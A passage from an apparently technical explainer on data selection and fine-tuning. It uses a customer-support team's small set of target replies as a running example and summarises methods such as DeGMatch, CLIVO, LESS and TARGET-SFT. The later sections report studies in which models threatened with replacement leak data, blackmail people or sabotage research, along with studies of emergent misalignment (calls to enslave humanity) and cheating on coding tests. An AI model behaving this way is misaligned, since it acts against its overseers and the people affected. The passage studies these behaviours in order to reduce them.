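If the target replies are short, $\langle c, h\rangle$ is large for other short replies, regardless of topic. Adding more short replies to the target set would only make the estimate of $c$ more precise.

Length can also affect gradients more directly. Most methods average the gradient over a response's tokens. This partly cancels the parts specific to single tokens and keeps the parts common to all of them, so the gradients of long responses may resemble one another. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of the gradients' squared norm that lay along their average direction. It was 1.6% for ordinary instruction data with a median of 33 response tokens, and 43.8% for worked solutions with a median of 4,826. Cutting the same long solutions to 256 tokens lowered the share from 46% to 3%.

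They then tested whether target examples still influence the selection under these conditions. One target set had 50 solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They replaced each solution with one matched for length and model loss, taken from outside the part of the pool most relevant to the AIME. The original and replacement sets produced very similar rankings of 30,000 candidates, with a correlation of 0.86. Most of the ranking therefore came from broad properties of the solutions that had little to do with the AIME.

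DeGMatch subtracts the average candidate gradient from every gradient, then removes the 50 directions along which the candidates vary most. These directions account for 87% to 89% of the variance. The strongest correlates with gradient size (0.86) and the next with solution length (0.66). With only the average subtracted, the correlation between the rankings from the real and substitute targets was 0.87, and also removing 50 random directions left it at 0.87. Removing the top 50 directions instead lowered it to 0.28. Statistically adjusting for length, loss and gradient size lowered it only to between 0.70 and 0.79, so the shared structure includes more than those three properties.

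Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 solutions selected from about 94,000. The table gives its average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 random solutions | 55.0% |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS | 57.0% |
| The 10,000 longest | 58.7% |
| All 94,000 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 chosen by DeGMatch | 60.7% |

The full method has other parts, including a filter that first keeps problems similar in meaning to the targets. In a smaller comparison on four competition tests, removing the average and the 50 directions raised the score from 44.9% to 45.9%. Each score came from a single training run, and the random sampling of answers alone gives a standard error of about one point on each test. The evidence that the removal makes the ranking depend on the targets is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces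 better models. The method also still favoured long solutions after the removal. The 3,000 top-ranked solutions contained 30.8 million tokens, compared with 28.5 million before.

The support team's replies are short, so a common direction probably matters less for them than for long solutions. But DeGMatch uses only the candidate pool to estimate which directions to remove. If the team's replies share one writer's habits and those habits are rare in the pool, the habits may not lie along any of the 50 directions, and the method would leave them in the target gradient.

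### Learning which examples to use

Target examples can also be chosen by how well their loss predicts a model's performance. An example whose loss falls whenever a model gets better at the task is useful for selection, even if it doesn't look typical. *CLIVO* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses validation examples this way for models that handle both images and text.

The researchers divided 8 million training examples into 100 clusters, trained 128 probe models on different mixtures of the clusters, and scored each probe on real benchmarks. They also trained a separate "expert" model on each cluster. To approximate the model that a given mixture would produce, they averaged the experts' weights in the same proportions as the mixture. They then measured the loss of these merged models on 10,000 possible validation examples.

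For each example, CLIVO measures how well ranking the mixtures by their loss on it matches ranking them by real score. It averages the agreement over all the probes with the agreement over the better half, to favor examples that also distinguish good mixtures from one another. It keeps the 64 best examples and fits a nonnegative weight to each so that the weighted loss predicts the benchmark score.

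Wang and colleagues tested the weights on mixtures not used in the fitting. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and real scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Target ability | 64 examples, equal weights | 64 examples, learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| General visual understanding | 0.619 | 0.714 |
| Reading documents and charts | 0.379 | 0.461 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.589 | 0.596 |
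| Overall | 0.470 | 0.591 |

Learned weights helped with all four targets, although only slightly for knowledge. Testing on held-out mixtures is essential because, with so many possible examples, some will correlate with the scores by chance. With 128 probes, the highest correlation among 10,000 unrelated examples would be expected to exceed 0.3.

Wang and colleagues could do this because they had benchmarks for the abilities they wanted. The support team would need people to rate replies from many trained models, which would cost far more than writing new target examples, so it has to rely on cheaper tests.

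### Tests before training

The simplest test is a table of incidental features. The team draws 200 recent customer messages at random, has two experienced agents note what a good reply to each would need, and compares the results with its own 20 replies. The table's last column gives the probability that a random set of 20 would have a count at least as far from the expected number in the same direction.

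| Feature | Target set | Fresh cases | Chance in a random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply under 120 words | 18 of 20 | 50% | 0.02% |
| Written by the same agent | 15 of 20 | 25% | under 0.01% |
| Refuses a request | 0 of 20 | 15% | 4% |
| Customer is angry | 1 of 20 | 20% | 7% |
| Opens with an apology | 12 of 20 | 55% | 41% |

Length and authorship differ greatly from what random sampling would produce, while the number of apologies is consistent with it. The absence of refusals would be weak evidence by itself, since a team that checks 20 features should expect about one result below the 5% level by chance. But the team also knows why refusals are missing, because it collected replies that customers had thanked it for. The table has little power to detect problems with rarer features, since a feature found in 5% of cases is absent from 36% of random sets of 20.

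A table covers only the features someone thought to list, and its individual rows don't show which features occur together. The agent who wrote 15 of the replies wrote only short ones, so "short" and "written by this agent" are nearly the same feature in this set. Cross-tabulating the suspicious rows reveals such overlaps.

The team can also split the set into random halves and compare their average gradients, as the previous section suggested. High agreement means little noise, but an incidental feature shared by the examples also raises agreement while making the average gradient less accurate. Suppose the feature adds a component $c$ to each example's gradient that is as long as the true gradient $g$ and perpendicular to it, and that the noise in each example is three times as long as $g$. With 20 examples, $c$ raises the expected cosine between the halves from 0.53 to 0.69 but lowers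 the cosine between the full average and $g$ from 0.83 to 0.64.

Splitting by a suspected feature is more informative. The team could compare the gradient of the 15 replies written by one agent with that of the other five, then repeat the comparison for random splits of 15 and five. If agreement is clearly lower for the split by writer than for the random splits, the writer's habits are affecting the gradient, unless that agent also handles different kinds of message. The team can also use the substitution test of Lee and colleagues, swapping each target reply for an unrelated one of similar length and loss and ranking the pool again. If the order barely changes, the target replies add little to the ranking beyond their length and loss.

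A third check measures how likely each reply becomes once the model has seen the rest. Write $T_{-i}$ for the other 19 examples, which the team places in the prompt, and $n_i$ for the number of tokens in reply $y_i$. The gain per token is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\Big[\log \pi(y_i \mid x_i, T_{-i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

A gain of 0.5 means the other examples multiply the probability of each token by about 1.65 on average. Suppose eight of the main agent's replies gain more than 0.5 and the two long replies gain less than 0.1. The eight nearly repeat what the set already contains. The long ones are unusual, but each could be a mistake or the only good example of a rare case, so someone has to read them. Deleting every reply with a low gain would make a narrow set narrower. A set whose replies all share the same fault would also score well, because each faulty reply makes the others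 more predictable.

Finally, the team can test whether a classifier can tell its 20 target messages from 20 fresh real ones. It hides one message at a time, trains a simple classifier on the other 39, and has it guess which group the hidden message came from. If the two groups come from the same distribution, the classifier should get about half right. As a rough guide, 26 or more correct guesses would happen about 4% of the time by luck. The 40 guesses aren't independent, so shuffling the group labels and repeating the test gives a better threshold.

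Suppose the classifier gets 31 right, mainly from the words "snow" and "storm". Then most of the target messages came from one spell of bad weather, a feature nobody had listed in the table. At this sample size, the test detects only large differences. Reliably distinguishing 60% accuracy from chance would take about 150 guesses.

A classifier given only messages can't detect a wrong link between message and reply. To test the link, the team has to write approved replies to the fresh messages and give the classifier each message with its reply. Ordinary replies from the company's archive are a poor substitute because the classifier could distinguish them from the target replies by their lower quality, and the team would wrongly conclude that the target set is unrepresentative.

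### Repairing the 20 replies

Adding more replies of the same kind wouldn't fix these faults. The team first drops the eight replies by the main agent that were most predictable from the rest of the set, which leaves 12. It then writes 12 new replies to messages from other months. If other agents wrote all the long ones, there would be a new overlap between author and length, so the main agent writes five long replies and the others write three short and four long.

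| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent, original set | 15 | 0 |
| Other agents, original set | 3 | 2 |
| Main agent, repaired set | 7 | 5 |
| Other agents, repaired set | 6 | 6 |

The main agent still wrote half of the repaired set, twice that agent's share of real replies. This imbalance matters little now that the agent's replies vary in length almost as much as other agents' replies.

Four of the new replies are refusals, which makes 17% of the set, close to the 15% in the fresh cases. Two are short and two are long. The main agent writes one of the long ones, and other agents write the other three. The team pairs each refusal with a similar request that it grants elsewhere in the set, and changes only the fact that decides the case, such as the date of the claim. Four of the 12 new messages come from angry customers. The team refuses one of these requests and grants the other three,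 so that anger doesn't predict the answer.

Four refusals may be too few to cover every reason for refusing. The team could include eight in a set of 24, but refusals would then make up a third of the average gradient instead of 15%. To correct for this, the team can weight each example by the real share of its type divided by that type's share of the set. Each refusal would get a weight of 0.45 and each other example 1.28. This returns refusals to 15% of the average while keeping the wider range of refusals in the set.

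## Fine-tuning directly on the target set

The simplest use of the repaired target set is to train on it. The support team now has 24 replies. In batches of eight, one pass through the set gives three parameter updates, and ten passes give 30. Most training programs leave the customer's words out of the loss, since the model doesn't need to learn to write complaints.

With so few replies, the model sees each one many times. It can lower the loss by learning a pattern that also applies to new messages, such as giving a delivery date, or by memorising the 24 replies. Suppose the company delivers equally often on six days of the week, and nothing in the prompts reveals the day. No general rule can then give the right day a probability above 1/6, so the average loss on that token can't fall below $\log 6$, or about 1.79, without memorisation. If it falls to 0.5, the model has memorised which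 day goes with which customer.

Training on such replies also teaches the model to state a date it cannot know. The team should put the tracking record in the prompt so that the model can base the date on it.

### What the loss rewards

Here is one of the short replies:

> Hi Sam, thank you for getting in touch. I am sorry that your parcel has not arrived. Flooding closed our Leeds depot on Monday. We will deliver it on Thursday. If there is anything else we can help with, please let us know. Kind regards, Priya, Customer Care

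If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the reply has 57 tokens. The two sentences the team cares about most, which give the cause and the new date, contain 15. The other 42 are in courtesies that could appear in almost any reply. The loss figures in this table are illustrative.

| Part of the reply | Tokens | Loss per token before training | Share of loss | Loss per token after several passes | Share of loss |
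|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting and thanks | 10 | 1.2 | 14% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Apology | 10 | 1.0 | 12% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Cause and new date | 15 | 2.4 | 43% | 1.8 | 87% |
| Closing offer and sign-off | 22 | 1.2 | 31% | 0.1 | 7% |

The total loss falls by 63%, but 83% of that fall comes from the courtesies. The model learns these fastest because nearly the same words recur in every reply, so every update reinforces them. After that, most of the remaining loss is on causes and dates. If the prompts don't supply those facts, the model can reduce this loss mainly by memorising them.

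The team can leave the greeting and sign-off out of the loss, as it does with the customer's message. The model still processes them as context but keeps its usual greeting and sign-off. This works for phrases that someone can mark in advance, but not for tone or sentence length, which involve every token.

Long replies also count for more than short ones if the program averages the loss over all tokens in a batch. The repaired set has 13 short replies and 11 long ones. With 60 tokens in each short reply and 200 in each long one, the long replies get 74% of the weight in the loss, even though the set is nearly balanced by number of replies. Averaging the loss within each reply first, and then across replies, gives every reply the same weight.

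### When to stop

The team can't use the training loss to decide when to stop, because it keeps falling while the model memorises. The team could divide its replies into six groups of four and train six models, leaving a different group out of each. After each pass through the training data, it would measure each model's loss on the replies left out and average the six results. If the average is lowest after four passes, the team trains the final model on all 24 replies for four passes. Each refusal should stay in the same group as the similar request that the team granted, or a model will be tested on a near-copy of a message it trained on. The team should also score only the tokens that carry the decision and the facts, because other tokens, such as the greeting, would otherwise dominate the average.

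Even then, the held-out loss can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues trained their LIMA model for 15 passes and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and the tenth, because held-out loss didn't track the quality of the model's writing. A held-out reply is only one of many that the team would accept, and a model that assigns more probability to a different good reply gets a high loss on the held-out one. The team also needs to read some of the model's replies after each pass.

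### SFT as the choice of a target distribution

The loss treats each liked reply as the only right answer. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, make this assumption explicit and then relax it. They ask what distribution over the next token a loss pushes the model towards, and write that target as

$$Q_t = \gamma_t\,\delta_{y_t} + (1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde\pi_t$$

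Here $\delta_{y_t}$ puts all the probability on the token in the example, $\tilde\pi_t$ is a distribution over plausible alternatives, and $\gamma_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to trust the example. Training changes each token's score in proportion to its probability under $Q_t$ minus its current probability under the model. Standard SFT is the case $\gamma_t = 1$.

Many variants of SFT fit the formula. Multiplying a token's loss by a weight $w$ below 1 is the same as setting $\gamma_t = w$ and filling the remaining $1 - w$ of the target with the model's own current distribution. Leaving out the greeting sets $w = 0$, so the target for those tokens matches the model's current distribution and produces no update. Penalties for departing from a reference model, such as the KL penalty in the previous section, move the remaining probability towards the reference model's distribution.

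Xie and colleagues propose TARGET-SFT, which sets $\gamma_t$ to the model's current probability for the observed token and draws the alternatives partly from a teacher, a second model that has already learned to follow instructions. Suppose the liked reply continues "We will" with "deliver". The model gives "deliver" a probability of 0.5 and "bring" and "discard" 0.25 each, while the teacher gives the three words 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. If the alternatives come entirely from the teacher, the targets are as follows, with the push on each score in brackets.

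| Method | "deliver" | "bring" | "discard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.25) |
| SFT weighted by the model's probability | 0.75 (+0.25) | 0.125 (−0.125) | 0.125 (−0.125) |
| TARGET-SFT | 0.80 (+0.30) | 0.19 (−0.06) | 0.01 (−0.24) |

Weighting halves every push, but like standard SFT it doesn't distinguish a good synonym from a disastrous word. With a teacher, the push against "discard" is four times the push against "bring". The teacher supplies some of the information that a rejected reply would have, but only to the extent that its preferences match the team's.

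In tests on mathematics and medicine, TARGET-SFT had the highest average accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on 67,000 worked solutions, the average over five mathematics benchmarks was 16.7% with standard SFT, 32.9% with probability weighting and 38.1% with TARGET-SFT. On medical questions, however, probability weighting lowered the average of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.4% to 38.6%, while TARGET-SFT reached 47.7%. Probability weighting reduces how much the model learns from any low-probability token, whether the token is an arbitrary choice of words or a fact the model has yet to learn.

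The support team's replies contain both kinds of token. Priya's favourite phrases are improbable, and so is the "30" in "within 30 days of posting". If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.02, weighting cuts that token's gradient to a fiftieth of its unweighted size. A general teacher wouldn't help, since it has no information about the company's deadline either. These experiments used at least 15,000 examples and a single pass, so they show little about how the methods behave on 24 replies and many passes.

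### When several answers are correct

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a learner that sees one correct answer to each question and must give any correct answer to new ones. Maximising likelihood, which is what SFT does, works well if the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers is simple, meaning that it belongs to a small known set of possibilities. If instead only the rule for what counts as correct is assumed to be simple, and the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way, maximising likelihood can fail even though every demonstration is correct.

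Their smallest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. The true rule accepts only 0, and the other accepts both, so every demonstration is 0. A learner can match every demonstration and still adopt the looser rule, which allows it to answer 1 to any question it hasn't seen. More demonstrations don't help if most future questions are new. The support team had this problem when all of its replies granted the request.

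The natural remedy, assuming that the demonstrator picks evenly among the correct answers, favours stricter rules but can also fail. Suppose a message has 20 possible replies. The true rule accepts 11 of them, a rival rule accepts 10, and the only reply both accept is the one the team always sends. That reply has a probability of 1/10 under the rival rule and 1/11 under the true rule, so maximum likelihood selects the rival. It then spreads its answers evenly over the rival's ten replies, only one of which is correct. It is therefore right only 10% of the time, however many copies of the demonstration are in the training data.

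Joshi and colleagues describe a learner that avoids both failures by choosing a single safe answer instead of imitating a distribution. It starts with a weight of 1 on every candidate rule and gives the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight. After seeing the demonstration, it drops every rule under which the demonstration is wrong, then doubles the weight of the remaining rules under which its answer was wrong. In the case with 20 replies, the learner picks the shared reply at once because that reply is correct under both rules.

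This learner's total weight starts at $|R|$, the number of candidate rules, and never rises above it. The true rule's weight doubles with each mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the total. Therefore $2^M \le |R|$, and with a million candidate rules the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

Nobody can list the rules a language model might infer and keep a weight on each. The failures are also worst cases, because the learner in the theory can answer unseen questions in any way consistent with its data. A real model tends to carry its habits over from similar prompts, and SFT on a small set relies on this tendency. Which habits carry over depends on what the model learned before.

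### Same examples, different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, varied what the model learned earlier and kept the fine-tuning examples the same. The examples were chats in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value.

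The researchers wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on synthetic documents discussing a different spec, a stage they call midtraining. They then ran SFT on both copies with the same cheese chats. The copy with the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the chats contributed. The pattern held across four training runs.

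They then applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking data. The fine-tuning data contained only short chats. When midtraining came before fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. With SFT on chats that included written reasoning, but no midtraining, the rates were 48% and 14%.

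Midtraining also let Qwen2.5-32B reach the same result with about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data. But the smallest fine-tuning set still had 1,250 examples, the midtraining used 41 million tokens, and the comparison across data sizes used one training run per size. On Qwen3-32B, SFT alone matched midtraining followed by SFT when there were enough examples that included reasoning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is a reason for caution. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, and another on the same number about AIs choosing badly. The documents had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions close to their content. After reasoning training, however, the two copies behaved alike on most chat tests, and on realistic agent tasks neither differed significantly on average from a model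 trained without the documents. The documents were mostly fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a spec, and the researchers added no demonstrations of aligned behaviour afterwards. Both results may therefore be right, with documents having the most effect when later examples rely on what the documents explain.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, included the assistant's reasons in the training examples. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. They first used SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Training instead on responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three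 times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

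The advice data is quite unlike the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks it through. Training on these chats matched the best test result with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and the resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate automated audit. Training on cases like the test had improved test results but not the results of such audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on cases like the test is therefore risky, because it removes the warning sign of a poor test score and leaves most of the misaligned behaviour.

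Response quality mattered a great deal. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, close to its starting value. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

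The easiest lesson for the support team to apply is to write the reason into each reply. "We can't refund this claim because it reached us on day 31, and our limit is 30 days" gives the model a rule to connect with the decision, whereas "Unfortunately, we can't refund this claim" is consistent with dozens of rules. Even Kutasov and colleagues' smallest dataset was hundreds of times larger than the team's 24 replies, so reasons may help less here, but they take little effort to add.

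### When narrow data changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior much more broadly than intended. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026. It also produced statements that AI should enslave humanity and gave violent advice in response to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the selected questions.

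Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the insecure code with prompts that presented it as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither had the broad effect. The code in the security-course version was nearly the same, but the models learned something different from it because the request gave an innocent reason for it. This educational control may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

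The effect isn't limited to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice in the same fields didn't cause it. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than blatant errors, which matters for a target set because reviewers are likely to miss subtle errors.

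Their explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen the malicious ones. They compared GPT-4o before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Nadaf found a similar effect with a small set of directions taken from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without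 the broad misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test prompt was to the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Prompts that told a model to act evil did not show this pattern. The misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average when advice was rewritten as code, or code as advice, with the content unchanged.

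The format result fits a finding in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. Distance predicts where bad behaviour will appear, while personas are meant to explain what changes inside the model, so the two accounts only partly overlap. The distance result is more useful for the support team because it suggests that an unwanted habit will spread first to prompts that resemble support messages in form as well as topic.

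Stopping training early probably won't prevent broad damage. Nadaf found that the pattern of change across unrelated questions was present after 20 updates and kept the same form up to 375. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad damage.

Correcting the model afterwards looks easier, though the evidence is mixed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 benign examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery. A model trained on risky financial advice improved sharply after 40 safe examples and stayed safe when they repeated the risky training. But the safe answers turned out to be much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers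 matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the risky data could misalign the model again, so the difference in length had produced most of the apparent change in values. This doesn't overturn the result with 200 examples, which used a different model and different data, but anyone repeating it should match the lengths.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether the effects of good examples can spread as far as those of bad ones. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers generated conversations to test 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, in 12 fields. Each conversation came with criteria for a good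 response. They replaced 5% of an ordinary training mix with this data and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of training on the ordinary mix alone.

The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside the trait dataset, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the trait data covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. One drawback was that refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

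Reinforcement learning may account for part of this success. SFT trains a model to reproduce everything in a response, including a greeting, whereas a grader with criteria for honesty gives no credit for the greeting. When good and bad responses share a greeting, its effects tend to cancel, as in DPO. One control suggests that the criteria matter. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked.

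Reinforcement learning can also spread bad behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it to reward bad advice and got broad misalignment. SFT can spread good behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues showed with 3 million tokens of advice. In all these cases the model seems to have learned something wider than the task, and whether the effect was good or bad depended on what the examples or rewards had in common. The advice data and the trait criteria both identified the reasons or qualities behind a good response, which the model would have to infer from a plain set of liked replies.

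Other differences could matter as much. The OpenAI evaluations may test some of the same qualities as the traits, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, and 5% of a large training run is far larger than a small target set. The most informative missing comparison is SFT on the highest-scoring responses to the same conversations. If that worked as well, the criteria would explain most of the improvement, and a team could get much of the benefit by carefully choosing and rewriting its examples.

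## Using the target set to select supervised training data

The support team can use its 24 replies to choose, say, 5,000 of the 100,000 examples in its candidate pool, then train on those examples instead of the replies. The model then learns from thousands of different responses, so it is less likely to memorise any one of them. But it can only learn what the pool contains, and no general dataset includes this company's 30-day limit on claims. The selected data might improve how the model explains a refusal, but the team would have to supply the deadline some other way, such as in the prompt.

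### The LESS procedure

Researchers who propose a new selection method usually compare it with LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its score comes from a first-order expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line over a small change in the parameters. If training moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the loss on a target example $z$ becomes approximately

$$\ell(\theta'; z) \approx \ell(\theta; z) + \big\langle \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; z),\; \theta' - \theta \big\rangle$$

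A plain gradient step on a candidate $x$ sets $\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x)$. Substituting this gives

$$\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta'; z) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; z),\; \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x) \big\rangle$$

This is the dot product used earlier to estimate how many target examples are needed, computed here for a single target. When it is positive, training on $x$ lowers the loss on $z$, even if the two examples share no topic or words.

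LESS turns this into a selection method in four stages.

1. **Warm-up training.** Gradients depend on the model's current parameters, and the parameters during the final training run depend on data that nobody has chosen yet. LESS gets round this circle with a stand-in run. It trains the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and saves a copy after each pass.
2. **Compressed gradients.** The warm-up trains only a LoRA add-on, which has less than 2% as many parameters as Llama-2-7B. LESS then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. For the team's pool, four copies of these vectors would take about 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Full gradients for a model with 7 billion parameters would take 1.4 petabytes per saved copy.
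3. **Similarity to each target.** LESS measures the cosine between each candidate's vector and each target's vector at every saved copy, and adds up the results weighted by the learning rate. If the target set has known subtasks, such as languages, it first averages the target gradients within each subtask.
4. **Selection.** Each candidate's score is its highest similarity to any subtask. LESS keeps the top 5% of the pool and trains the final model on them.

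LESS makes two corrections to the plain expansion. The first accounts for Adam, the optimiser most developers use for fine-tuning, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Adam's step on a candidate therefore doesn't exactly follow that candidate's gradient, so LESS uses the Adam step, written $\Gamma$, for candidates and the ordinary gradient for targets.

The other correction is for length. Averaging over tokens cancels more of the gradient in long responses, so short ones tend to have longer gradients. Suppose the target gradient has length 1. A short candidate has a gradient of length 4 and a cosine of 0.3 with the target, while a long candidate has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Their dot products with the target are 1.2 and 0.8, so the short candidate wins, although its gradient is much less well aligned. Xia and colleagues found that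 dot products heavily favoured short examples and led to markedly worse models. With both corrections, the score over $N$ saved copies $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ is

$$\text{score}(x, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_i; z),\; \Gamma(\theta_i; x)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during pass $i$.

In tests on a pool of about 270,000 examples with no obvious data for the target tasks, training on the selected 5% often beat training on the whole pool. Data selected with a small model also worked for larger models and for models from other families. The candidates' vectors don't depend on the targets, so a team can store and reuse them for its next target set.

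Each candidate's score still doesn't depend on the other candidates, so two nearly identical replies can both score highly, even though the second adds little once the model has trained on the first.

### Highest similarity or taking turns

After computing each candidate's similarity to each target, the team must decide how to combine the similarities. Suppose it can pick three of six candidates for three of its replies.

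| Candidate | Late parcel | Refused claim | Address change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| F | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Ranking candidates by their highest similarity to any target selects A, B and C, all because of their similarity to the late-parcel reply. Ranking by average similarity across the targets selects the same three. Neither rule picks anything for refusals or address changes, because the pool contains closer matches for late parcels. Round-robin selection instead goes through the targets in turn and takes the closest remaining candidate for each, which selects A, D and E.

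Round-robin gives every target the same number of picks, even if the pool has few good matches for it. With 24 target replies and 5,000 picks, each reply gets about 208. If only 30 candidates resemble the address-change reply, its other 178 picks are close to arbitrary. A mistaken target reply would also get the same number of picks as the others.

Other rules borrow from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. They give each target an equal amount of "mass", distribute it among nearby candidates, and select the candidates that receive the most. KNN-Uniform spreads each target's mass evenly over its nearest neighbours. KNN-KDE gives less to candidates in crowded regions, to avoid selecting too many near-duplicates. Unbalanced optimal transport (UOT) finds the most efficient plan for all the targets together and doesn't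 require every candidate to receive mass.

### Comparing the choices separately

Earlier papers changed the data representation, the selection rule and the number of selected examples together, which made it hard to tell what produced a gain. Nayak and colleagues varied them separately. They compared LESS gradients with two representations that take less compute. RDS+ is an average of the language model's internal activations over an example, with more weight on later tokens. EMBED is the output of a small off-the-shelf model that turns text into vectors. The pool had about 198,000 examples from Tulu V2, a public instruction dataset, and the main experiments trained Llama-2-7B.

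They first tested whether training on data closer to the target set gives a lower loss on the target examples. For each representation, they ordered the pool by round-robin selection, divided it into ten equal parts from closest to farthest, and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each part. When gradients were the representation, the loss rose steadily as the training data got farther from the target set. The other two representations showed weak or inconsistent trends, and sometimes the farthest part gave the lowest loss.

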